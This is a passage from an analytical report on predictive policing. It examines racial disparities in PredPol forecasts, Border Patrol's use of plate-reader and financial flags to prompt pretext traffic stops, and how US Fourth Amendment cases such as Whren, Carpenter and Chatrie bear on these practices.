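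Block groups are much bigger than PredPol's boxes, so their averages can hide who lives where the predictions fall. In one mostly white block group in the Northridge area of Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost all the residents were Latino. The reporters found 46 mostly white block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census, and in 36 of them the predictions concentrated on blocks with more Black or Latino residents. The method can also overstate how heavily a group is targeted. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions were for shopping-centre car parks and sports fields, but the analysis counted them as targeting the affluent white residents nearby.

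PredPol made especially many predictions for public housing. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that it issued 2,900 predictions in 29 months for Buena Vista, a complex of 111 low-income homes in Elgin, Illinois, compared with 154 for a mostly white area four miles north.

### Does crime explain the gap?

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He pointed out that one department had set up too many shifts, which produced extra predictions, and that the files included test reports for about 20 departments that had stopped using the software. The reporters had already removed the test reports, but they kept the extra predictions because police had received them.

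His main defence was that the software does not use data on residents' race or income, and that some areas got more boxes because people there reported more crime. This could well be true. The Markup compared the forecasts with census and arrest data, but not with an independent measure of crime, so its analysis cannot show how much of the gap was unjustified.

Uneven reporting could also explain part of the gap, as it did in the Bogotá simulation. The Markup cites federal surveys in which people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less, and white victims of violence were less likely to call the police than Black or Latino victims. These differences would make poorer areas look somewhat more dangerous relative to richer ones than they are.

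PredPol maps only the top-ranked boxes, so a small difference in recorded crime can produce a huge difference in predictions. A 12% difference in reporting might therefore explain why the complex in Elgin had 19 times as many predictions as the white area. That ratio shows how much more police attention the software recommended for the complex, but it is a poor measure of either crime or bias.

Some departments also gave the software more than victims' reports. Elgin's deputy police chief said the algorithm used incidents that led to arrests at Buena Vista as well as emergency calls. Four departments used PredPol to predict drug crime, and one of them, in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions. MacDonald said the company advised clients against predicting drug crime but left the decision to them, while Piscataway's police chief could not recall any such advice.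 The defence that PredPol relied on crimes with clear victims therefore fails for these departments, and the Oakland simulation of drug forecasts is much more relevant to them.

### Records from unlawful policing

Police can corrupt their own records. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, use the term "dirty data" for records that corrupt, biased or unlawful policing has produced or distorted. The term covers arrests based on planted evidence and crime figures that police deliberately kept low by leaving out crimes. In a survey, more than a hundred retired senior New York officers said that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. A forecast that excludes arrests to avoid bias would still lack those victims' complaints.

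Researchers found 13 places in the United States where police had used or developed predictive tools around the time that investigators or courts were dealing with illegal or biased policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct were available to the predictive system. Chicago's system took in such records directly. The researchers judged the risk of this to be extremely high in New Orleans, but had too little public information to assess it properly in Maricopa County, Arizona.

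The study found that the tainted records were available to forecasting tools, but it did not establish that the tools used them or measure how much they changed any forecast. The effect would depend on the tool. Officers who plant drugs may barely affect a map of burglaries reported by householders, but they could distort the risk score of the person they arrested for a long time. Court-ordered reforms typically change how officers behave but leave the old records in place. PredPol's model would have dropped those records after 365 days, whereas an arrest can stay on someone's record for decades.

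P. Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, has argued that researchers should find and correct biases in police data rather than reject the data. Richardson and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, because a single set of records can contain several kinds of manipulation at once. Statistical correction works best when someone knows how the error arose, which is harder to know when an officer has invented an offence and has reason to make the record look normal.

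### When police do too little

Unequal policing can also leave some neighbourhoods with less help. In 2022 a team at the University of Chicago published a model that learns how crimes in one part of a city relate to later crimes elsewhere, including miles away. It divides Chicago into squares about 1,000 feet across and forecasts violent and property crime roughly a week ahead.

The team reported an accuracy of about 90%, but this figure is the area under the curve, a measure of ranking, not a hit rate. For a given square, it is roughly the chance that the model scores a random day with a crime higher than a random day without one.

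In the researchers' Chicago data, a square had about a 7% chance of a property crime on a given day. Out of 1,000 daily forecasts for individual squares, about 70 would therefore be for days with a crime there. The researchers' figures imply that if police set the warning threshold to catch 80% of those crimes, the model would correctly flag 56 and wrongly flag about 298, so only about 16% of its warnings would be right. A stricter threshold could raise that share to 43%, but it would miss more crimes. The researchers also report a conventional accuracy of 93% for property crime, which a forecast of "no crime" everywhere would match.

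The researchers then used the model to study the police by simulating a rise in crime. Arrests went up in wealthier neighbourhoods and down in poorer ones. The researchers concluded that police with limited resources prioritise wealthy areas at the expense of the rest of the city, and found signs of the same bias in other large US cities. Ishanu Chattopadhyay, one of the developers, described the model in a University of Chicago announcement as a "digital twin" for testing what happens if crime or enforcement changes.

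This finding is compatible with the complaint that police concentrate on poor neighbourhoods, because the model counts arrests for crimes such as assault, burglary and theft, and leaves out traffic stops and drug searches. Officers could frequently search a district's young men and still solve few of its burglaries. The finding also comes from changing numbers in a statistical model, not from observing how officers respond to a real rise in crime. Arrests might be lower in poor areas partly because witnesses there are less willing to come forward.

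It is unclear how a city should respond to such a finding. The developers recommended moving patrols to where the need is greatest, which could bring more police into neighbourhoods where residents already complain of too many. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people, mostly in the Chicago area, about the model and police bias. Some wanted to allocate patrols more fairly, while others saw the same evidence as a reason to reject predictive policing or to fund communities instead. The sample is too small to show how common each view is. No police department had deployed the model at the time.

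### Did the forecasts change whom police arrested?

Only 11 of the departments in the leaked data gave The Markup their arrest records. In those places, the reporters found that arrests in predicted areas were about as common on days without a prediction as on days with one. The forecasts may have made no difference, or officers may have ignored them. Plainfield's police, for instance, said they did not use the forecasts to direct patrols. Police in Portage, Michigan, supplied only two days of data on how officers responded.

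In all 11 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. This would be expected if the software sent police where they already went, so it does not show that the forecasts caused any arrests.

It is also hard to tell whether predictions led to individual arrests. The Markup reports that in February 2019 a Los Angeles officer stopped Corey Moses for smoking in a non-smoking area near a station, at a time when PredPol had predicted a crime there. The officer found a warrant for an unpaid fare-evasion fine, and Moses spent the night in jail. If the forecast brought the officer there, software meant to prevent serious crime led to an arrest over an unpaid fine. But police departments generally would not say whether the software had prompted such arrests, and the National District Attorneys Association said that none of the members it had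 polled knew of a case involving the software.

The randomised trial in Los Angeles is a better test. Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on days when police used the algorithm's map with arrests on days when they used an analyst's. They disclose that two of the three authors were directors of PredPol. In the table, the Black share is the percentage of Black people among the Black, Latino and white people arrested, and the North Hollywood counts are adjusted for the smaller number of algorithm days there.

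| Division | Black share of arrests, analyst days | Black share of arrests, algorithm days | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5% | 10.8% | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 14.9% | 14.9% | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 66.4% | 67.3% | 102 | 208 |

The ethnic mix of arrests across each division was almost identical on analyst days and algorithm days, and the total number of arrests did not change significantly. This is evidence against the fear that switching from an analyst to an algorithm would sharply increase arrests of minorities. The evidence is limited, though, because only about 6% of arrests on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so even a large change there would hardly show up in a division's totals.

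Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. In Southwest, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 71 to 158, and their share of box arrests rose from 70% to 76%. The study found no statistically significant change in the ethnic mix, but the Southwest arrests were so few that the figures are compatible with a change in the Black share between a fall of about 4 percentage points and a rise of about 17. The algorithm seems to have affected where police made arrests more than how many they made, though people living in the boxes could still notice the change.

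Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in Foothill. The crime counts behind this calculation are puzzling because they imply more than 16 crimes a day in Southwest's 20 boxes, although the whole division averaged only about eight burglaries and car crimes a day. Other kinds of crime would explain some of the difference, but probably not all. The counts may cover a longer period than the arrests, in which case the percentages are useful only for comparing the two maps.

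A finding of no difference also cannot show that either map was fair. Suppose Black people commit half the offences in a district but make up 70% of those arrested, because officers watch them more closely. If the analyst and the algorithm both send officers to the usual streets, the figure will be 70% on the analyst's days and the algorithm's days, and the test will find no difference. Detecting the bias would require an independent estimate of who commits offences. The authors acknowledge that their study does not show whether the arrests themselves were biased.

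The trial also did not measure stops. Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only 1.6% are arrests. The authors think it improbable that stops rose while arrests stayed level. That possibility deserves more weight than they give it, because if officers stopped more people on weaker grounds, most of the additional stops would have ended without an arrest.

In Britain, Amnesty International UK argued in its 2025 report *Automated Racism* that almost three-quarters of the country's police forces try to predict crime by racially profiling communities. Sacha Deshmukh of Amnesty said the systems "serve only to supercharge racism". The three-quarters figure measures how many forces use such tools, and it shows that the issue is not confined to a few American cities. It does not measure whether the tools make policing more unequal, which would require comparing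 stops and arrests with and without them.

### Do human analysts do better?

A city that gives up forecasting software still has to decide where to send its officers, and the Los Angeles trial found no sign that analysts make that choice more fairly. Arrests had about the same racial mix whether officers used the analysts' maps or the algorithm's. Officers had a map on every day of the trial, so it cannot show how ordinary patrols would have compared with either.

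Elgin's experience also suggests that the software was not the main cause of unequal policing. The deputy chief criticised PredPol's forecasts as "bias-by-proxy", and the department stopped using them. But he said officers spent so much time at Buena Vista because of police programmes focused on the complex. One resident, Brianna Hernandez, received an eviction notice after an officer from the department's housing unit arrested her boyfriend for trespassing there. PredPol had predicted a crime for that time, but the deputy chief said the prediction did not lead to the arrest.

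The leak gives some support to Ratcliffe's point that outsiders cannot inspect a sergeant's guess. Reporters could compare millions of PredPol's forecasts with census data, and few departments keep similar records of decisions made at roll call. But the reporters got the forecasts only because someone had left a server open, and campaigners in at least six cities had not known that their police used the software.

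Developers can also change an algorithm and test the effect before police use it. The Markup reports that a team led by one of PredPol's founders did this in 2018 with data from Indianapolis. The team found that the standard algorithm would have given Latino residents 2 to 4 times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. An adjusted version narrowed the gap. It was less accurate, but the researchers thought it might still outperform human predictions.

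PredPol did not adopt the change or send the study to its police clients. MacDonald said the adjusted version would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. His objection is serious if the recorded differences in crime are real, because patrols at hot spots do prevent some offences, but it is much weaker if those differences come from uneven reporting or past enforcement. Robert Cheetham, who created HunchLab, did try to even out the number of predictions each neighbourhood received, because he did not want police to use the maps "as an excuse for being around too much".

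## Can an algorithm's flag justify a stop, and can the person contest it?

Police departments rarely say whether a forecast led them to stop a particular person. There is better evidence from a US Border Patrol programme, where court files and officers' messages show how analysts' tips led to roadside searches. Tau and Burke (2025) revealed the programme in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, written for the Associated Press after they interviewed eight former officials and read thousands of pages of records.

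### From a number plate to a traffic stop

Border Patrol started the programme about a decade ago to catch people smuggling drugs and migrants. Roadside plate readers record a vehicle's journeys over time, creating what the agency calls a "pattern of life". An algorithm flags vehicles whose starting point, destination or route looks suspicious. An agent looks at the flag and may send a tip to local police, who find a traffic violation and pull the driver over.

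Border Patrol wrote its own criteria for what is suspicious. Drivers have attracted attention for using back roads, driving a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. One former official compared the system to the hunches agents used to develop in the field. The reasoning may be similar, but the cameras record millions of drivers, whereas an agent could watch only one road.

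Border Patrol also uses plate readers run by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and others that local police bought with federal grants. For a time it could search at least 1,600 cameras in 22 states that belonged to Flock Safety. The company says it has paused its pilot projects with the agency. Border Patrol has hidden some of its own cameras in traffic barrels, including one in the Phoenix area, more than 120 miles from Mexico. In 2017 its parent agency, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), said it would remove covert cameras once an investigation ended, but in some places they have become permanent.

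### Alek Schott and Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo

In March 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, for work. Federal agents knew he had spent the night at a hotel about 80 miles from the border, met a female colleague there in the morning and driven with her to a business meeting. Their tip reached sheriff's deputies in Bexar County through a WhatsApp group. According to *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026), Deputy Joel Babb knew his source only as "Kiki" and believed he worked at a federal intelligence centre in Laredo.

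Babb stopped Schott near San Antonio for drifting over the line at the edge of the road, but Schott's dashcam showed that he had stayed in his lane. His lawyers at the Institute for Justice describe the rest of the stop in *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*. Babb questioned Schott for about ten minutes and asked to search his truck. When Schott refused, Babb called for a drug dog. Footage shows the dog's handler gesturing upwards just before the dog jumped at the truck. The deputies treated the jump as an alert and searched the truck for nearly 40 minutes. They found nothing, and Babb told Schott, "Nine times out of ten, this is what happens."

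Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo drove for a small company that carries parcels from immigrant communities in South Carolina to families in Mexico. In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. Border Patrol had requested the stop, saying that his truck might contain contraband. He agreed to a search, and officers found no contraband.

The officer arrested him anyway on suspicion of money laundering, because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers who were used to paying that way. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the cash, truck and trailer. The owner of the company estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

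### How often are the flags right?

CBP says that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and constitutional protections govern their use. But nobody outside the agency knows how many drivers the programme has flagged or how many of those drivers were smuggling.

Former officials gave Tau and Burke conflicting accounts. One agent who had worked on the programme in California said it found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. An official from another part of the border knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. Both accounts could be true, since the California agent may have combined the patterns with other evidence. Babb's "nine times out of ten" suggests a much lower success rate, but it was a remark to a driver he had just searched rather than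 a count.

A hypothetical example shows how hard the 85% figure is to reach. Suppose one journey in 10,000 on a border highway involves smuggling, and the software flags 90% of those journeys and 1% of all others. Out of a million journeys, it would flag 90 smugglers and about 10,000 innocent drivers, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. To reach 85%, it could flag only about 16 innocent drivers, or one in 63,000.

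Software that relies on routes alone is very unlikely to be that precise, because many people make the same journeys as smugglers for ordinary reasons. An agent could still reach 85% by acting only on the few flags that other evidence supported. The figure would then depend more on the agent's judgement than on the algorithm.

### Tips from financial records

Border Patrol also looks for suspicious patterns in people's finances. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* identified the units that do this as Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. One is based near Spokane, Washington, and another near Laredo. They too send tips to local police.

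The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* recounts the case that exposed the teams. Montana's state highway patrol stopped Kyle Olson as he drove across the state, saying something was obstructing his number plate. A Border Patrol agent in the Spokane unit had told the highway patrol about financial activity "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Olson was carrying cannabis products from his job at a licensed farm in California to his home in Wisconsin. He was later charged with driving under the influence.

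Olson's case is a better result for the programme than the other two, because officers did find drugs, and taking cannabis across state lines has long been a federal offence. But wages from a legal cannabis farm might also have produced the pattern. Border Patrol refused to say what financial activity it monitors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pattern reflected trafficking or Olson's job.

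### What counts as reasonable suspicion

US police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, which means specific facts, rather than a hunch, suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. The standard is lower than probable cause, which police need to make an arrest or to search a car without consent. Courts consider all the circumstances together, and the Supreme Court has refused to say how likely guilt must be.

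Two Supreme Court decisions show how this applies to travel patterns. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a Border Patrol agent stopped a minivan on a back road in Arizona that smugglers took to avoid a checkpoint. The driver had slowed down and stiffened when he saw the agent, and his children had waved oddly. The Court upheld the stop because details with innocent explanations could be suspicious together. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), an agent stopped an air passenger who fitted a drug courier profile, partly because he had arrived early in the morning from Fort Lauderdale with little luggage. The Court found most of these details inadequate because they described a very large number of innocent travellers.

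An overnight trip to a town near the border looks much more like the second case. It would be weak grounds for a stop on its own, but it could count towards reasonable suspicion if an officer also saw something unusual.

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, says in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) that judges already let police rely on informants, tips and their own observations, so they will probably let them rely on algorithmic predictions too. She therefore doubts that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, will do much to restrain the software. Andrew Ferguson's *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012) makes a similar argument, comparing forecasts to informants' tips and to an officer's claim that a stop took place in a high-crime area.

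A court could test a flag much as it tests an informant's tip. Judges often ask whether an informant has been right before and whether police checked any of the details. They could ask how many earlier flags led to contraband and what the local officer saw before making the stop. Babb did not know his source's full name, so he could not have said how many of that source's earlier flags had led to contraband.

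### Why pretext stops are legal

Courts rarely have to decide whether a flag amounts to reasonable suspicion, because a traffic violation justifies the stop on its own. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plain-clothes officers in Washington had stopped a truck that waited too long at a junction, turned without signalling and sped away, and they saw crack cocaine inside. The defendants argued that the officers had used the traffic rules as an excuse to look for drugs. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the officers' motive did not matter, because they had probable cause to believe that the driver had broken a traffic law.

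The Court reasoned that the Fourth Amendment requires searches and seizures to be reasonable, and that some are reasonable whatever the officer's intent. It also rejected a test based on what a reasonable officer would normally do, because enforcement practices vary from place to place. It noted that people could still challenge stops based on race under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

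This rule is weak because almost everyone breaks some traffic law. Babb testified that under the Texas code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Texas police made about 6.8 million stops for alleged traffic violations in 2022, according to figures cited by the Institute for Justice, so they can easily pass off a stop prompted by a federal tip as routine.

The Supreme Court held in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) that police may not prolong a traffic stop to wait for a drug dog unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime. But an officer can meet that requirement without mentioning the algorithm. Babb said he called the dog because Schott was acting "real nervous" and giving few details about his trip. Schott's lawyers say the footage shows him calm and direct.

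Schott sued the county, and a federal jury found it liable on 28 September 2026. According to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026), the verdict centred on evidence that the alleged violation had not happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. That legal basis seems narrower than *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause* (Fox, 2026) suggests in calling the verdict an indictment of mass surveillance.

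The verdict therefore leaves both pretext stops and algorithmic tips legal. It would not help someone in Gutierrez Lugo's position, assuming he really was driving 5 mph over the limit. Such a driver would have to challenge the length of the stop, the search or the way the government tracked the vehicle. Challenging the tracking may become easier, because a federal judge has ruled that searching a month of vehicle records without a warrant was unconstitutional, according to WBAP's *Federal Judge Rules Warrantless Flock Search Violated Fourth Amendment* (2026).

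### What a forecast about a place says about a person

A plate-reader flag concerns one vehicle, but a place-based forecast gives police much less reason to suspect anyone in particular. In Los Angeles's Southwest Division, about 1% of the boxes PredPol's model chose had one of the predicted crimes during a shift. If 500 people pass through a box and each crime has one offender, a randomly chosen passer-by has a one in 50,000 chance of being the offender. The model's boxes had nearly five times as much crime as random ones, so the chance in a random box would be about one in 235,000.

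A passer-by in the predicted box is almost five times more likely to be an offender than one elsewhere, but the likelihood is still tiny. Police reply that they combine the forecast with what they see. Suppose an officer watches someone shine a torch into several parked cars, and thieves are 2,000 times more likely than other people to do that. The chance that this person is an offender would be about 4% in the predicted box and just under 1% elsewhere. The forecast could therefore affect a borderline decision, although the person's behaviour provides most of the evidence.

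Supreme Court decisions on high-crime areas follow roughly the same logic. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), the Court held that being in a neighbourhood frequented by drug users was not grounds for a stop. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), it allowed police to stop a man who ran when he saw them in an area known for drug dealing. A forecast could make this reasoning more precise if it picked out specific streets at specific times, but that precision could be misleading if the software was rarely right.

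Officers may also use forecasts in ways that the designers did not intend. Joh gives the example of an officer who concentrates on an area after seeing it predicted several times, even when there is no current prediction for it. She calls this a "handoff problem" because it arises when software passes its results to people. If the officer then stops someone there, a defence lawyer who asks for that day's forecast will find no prediction for the area.

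### What it would take to contest a flag

A person cannot challenge a flag without knowing it exists. Officers call these stops "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops because they conceal the tip. Babb testified that his reports usually give the vague reason "prior knowledge" for a stop. He had also deleted the WhatsApp group from his phone, although Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages. According to Reason's *mass surveillance is powering a new era of pretextual traffic stops* (2025), officers often keep the real reason for a stop secret even from courts.

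The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, compares the practice to parallel construction, in which investigators hide how they discovered evidence by finding a second explanation for it. The DEA used this method to conceal leads that came from the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance. In a whisper stop, police can likewise use the traffic violation to give the court a complete and lawful explanation that leaves out the tip.

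Someone who does learn of a flag needs to see the data and method behind it to contest it. If prosecutors bring charges, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires them to disclose evidence that would help the defendant on guilt or punishment. A tip that only explains why police chose a particular car may not qualify, especially since the officer's motive does not make the stop unlawful. Courts also let the government protect some informants and investigative techniques. A driver whom police search and release has no criminal case in which to request the data or method.

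Former officials told Tau and Burke that Border Patrol had even proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its plate readers. This would spare the defendant a conviction, but no judge would examine the method, and the agency could keep using it on other drivers. The "intelligence-only" rule for Prometheus, the British phone-analysis tool, similarly keeps the software's output from defence lawyers.

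According to the ACLU, Flock and two of its rivals advertise software that finds suspicious travel patterns. A company may refuse to show a defendant how such software works by claiming that it is a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a prison sentence although the judge had considered a risk score whose maker kept the weighting of its factors secret. The defendant could check the answers entered about him but not how the software had turned them into a score. Police may not know how the software works either, if their contract does not require the company to tell them.

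When the Associated Press requested records in Texas, CBP argued that releasing them would help people "anticipate weaknesses in a police department" and "avoid detection", and would put officers at risk. This is a good reason to withhold camera locations, because smugglers could use them to plan routes. The exact rules for flagging a journey may deserve protection too. But a judge could examine both in private, as judges already do with some informants' evidence. CBP could also publish how many flags led to stops, searches and seizures without revealing camera locations.

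Even full access to the data might not lead to a correction. The records about Schott and Gutierrez Lugo appear to have been accurate, because both men had made the journeys. They needed to challenge the rule that treated such journeys as suspicious, and correcting a date or a number plate would not have changed that rule.

A stop can also create false records. According to Charles, deputies later wrote that they had found traces of drugs in Schott's truck, although their body cameras showed no such evidence. An analyst who found that report on a data platform could take it as confirmation of the original flag. The Privacy Act lets people ask federal agencies to correct records about them, but agencies can exempt many law enforcement files from this right.

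Finally, the person needs a remedy. If police find drugs during an unlawful stop, a court may exclude them from the trial, but this doesn't help a driver who had no drugs. That driver can sue for damages, although officers have immunity unless they violated a clearly established right. A county is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation.

Schott met these conditions with unusually good evidence from a dashcam recording and free legal help from the Institute for Justice, which also represented the families in Pasco County. The sheriff's office had told him to sue if he was unhappy. He won four and a half years after the stop, and the jury awarded him $76, apparently a dollar for each minute that deputies held him. In the Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023), his lawyers also asked for an order against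 the county's practice, which only a judge can grant. They did not sue Border Patrol, so the verdict does not require the agency to stop flagging drivers or sending tips.

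## What does privacy law allow police to collect and combine?

The verdict in Alek Schott's case concerned what deputies did at the roadside, not how the government had tracked his journey. Privacy law covers the tracking, but it mostly regulates how police collect information. Much of a data platform's power comes later, when analysts combine records that police already hold. For example, officers may have lawfully copied a phone, photographed a number plate and taken a witness's address. A law that regulates only collection would not restrict the use of software to link those three records.

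US constitutional law is closest to this pattern. Germany's highest court treats combining records as an intrusion in itself. The rules in the rest of the European Union and in the United Kingdom fall between the two.

### The third-party doctrine and Carpenter

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, so an American court must first decide whether police conducted one. The usual test, from the wiretapping case *Katz v. United States* (1967), is whether officials intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If they did, they normally needed a warrant, which requires probable cause and must describe what police may search. Otherwise, the Amendment sets no limit.

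Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court let investigators take a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank without a warrant, reasoning that he had accepted the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials. If courts applied the doctrine literally today, it would leave most of what people do on a phone unprotected, because nearly every app sends data to a company.

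In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to records of the masts a suspect's phone had used, because such records reveal far more than bank deposit slips and people do not really choose to share them. A phone creates them automatically, and modern life is difficult without one. But the Court called its decision narrow. It covered seven or more days of records and left open whether police need a warrant for a shorter period.

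### Chatrie v. United States

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court removed that seven-day line in *Chatrie v. United States*. An armed man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached. Police obtained a geofence warrant, and Google eventually gave them three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and moved towards a residential district straight afterwards. He asked the courts to exclude the data. The federal appeals court split seven to seven on whether police had carried out a search.

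The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they had, even though they obtained data on only two hours of his movements. Four justices joined Elena Kagan's opinion, and Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

Kagan argued that Google's records were more intrusive than those in *Carpenter*. Mast records had located Carpenter's phone about 101 times a day, to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Google typically logged a phone 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Users also viewed and edited their location history like a diary, so they had good reason to think of it as their own.

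The government replied that two hours of movements reveal little. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment has never exempted small searches. The government also said that Chatrie had chosen to switch the feature on, as only about a third of account holders had. But Google repeatedly prompted users to do so, and warned those with Android phones that their devices would not work correctly without it. Google did not disclose in the prompt how often it would record their location.

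Kagan reasoned that limiting officers to two hours of data does little to restrict their power if they can choose any two hours from a record of everything. That argument could apply beyond Google to any large database that police can search at will.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. The appeals court must now consider whether the warrant was specific enough and whether police had probable cause at each of its three steps. The later steps look weakest, because officers could choose which users to examine more closely without meeting any stated criteria. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found those steps unconstitutional. She pointed out that police had first asked for more data on all 19 phones and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

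Chatrie's conviction will probably stand whatever the appeals court decides about the warrant, because courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered while relying on a warrant in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a commentary from the University of North Carolina, predicts that the evidence will be admitted here.

One of Samuel Alito's main objections in dissent was that the Court had issued an advisory opinion about an obsolete technique, since Google no longer keeps the data on its own servers. He also thought Google was no different from the bank in *Miller*. In his view, Chatrie had opted in to location tracking, and two hours of his movements around a credit union, a public place, were nothing like a record of someone's whole life. Amy Coney Barrett, who accepted *Carpenter*, agreed that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed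 his public movements.

Alito was most persuasive on where the new boundary lies. Card payments can reveal a visit to a clinic or a donation to a political party as clearly as a phone's location can, yet *Miller* still leaves bank records unprotected. He could not tell whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. Kagan answered that location data are far more revealing than bank records, but the gap has narrowed since 1976 because people now pay for almost everything by card. Border Patrol's tips about drivers' finances may depend on bank records.

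### Phone masts and number plates after Chatrie

Lower courts began applying the decision within weeks. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi cited it in ruling that tower dumps are unconstitutional general warrants, which give police sweeping authority to search without naming a suspect. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* (Smalley, 2026) reports that ruling and a more contested one about number-plate readers.

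The Oklahoma case began in May 2026, when a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signalling. Because her car had a California plate, he searched Flock's national database, which showed 50 sightings of the car in several states over a month. He stopped her, asked about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. On 1 October Judge Sara Hill excluded the drugs from evidence because the deputy had searched a month of her movements without a warrant. Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026).

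A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in September, in *United States v. Riley*. Police investigating two kidnappings had searched the Flock cameras of two cities and obtained four photographs from each. The court held that this was not a Fourth Amendment search, because so few images could not reveal the driver's full route or private associations. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, describes the case in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026).

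Both judges gave weight to how much the police had learned, and eight photographs reveal less than a month of travel records. But *Chatrie* rejected that kind of distinction for phones, so a court that wants to allow short plate searches needs another reason. The best one is that a fixed camera records only the road in front of it, while a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. That argument weakens as police add cameras, so the same search might be lawful in a town with five cameras and unlawful in a city with 500.

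The Oklahoma ruling could also limit pretext stops. Kyle's lane change would have justified the stop under *Whren*, but the court still excluded the evidence because the database search was unlawful. If other courts agree, agencies will not be able to make up for an unlawful search of travel records by waiting for a driver to break a traffic rule. The defence would still have to find out about the search, which is difficult when officers conceal their tips.

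Until *Chatrie*, judges had consistently allowed police to search plate records without a warrant. Tokson (2026) argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state decisions point towards requiring one, and notes that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers. Trial judges cannot settle the question nationally, but higher courts are considering it. A federal appeals court in the south-east heard arguments about plate readers in July, and the Institute for Justice is appealing against a decision that upheld Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia.

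### Location data that police buy

In *Chatrie*, police had compelled Google to produce the data. Agencies that buy location data from the advertising industry can argue that they compel nobody and pay for what any advertiser could buy. Kagan's opinion does not mention such purchases, and its wording offers support to both sides. In one passage the intrusion happens when police "demand" the information from a company, but in others it happens when they acquire or access it, which could include buying it.

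Her reasoning about privacy favours the phone's owner. NC Criminal Law gives the example of the Starbucks app, which collects customers' precise locations. Police would now normally need a warrant to demand those records from Starbucks. It would be strange if they could avoid one by buying the same data from a broker.

Gorsuch's reasoning is harder to extend. He treated location history as Chatrie's property, partly because Chatrie could delete it and Google had promised to guard it against unauthorised disclosure. Someone who lets an app sell their location by accepting its terms has a weaker claim to own that data. Even NACDL, the defence lawyers' association that helped litigate the case, suggests in its *Chatrie v. United States* only that the ruling could help limit police access through brokers.

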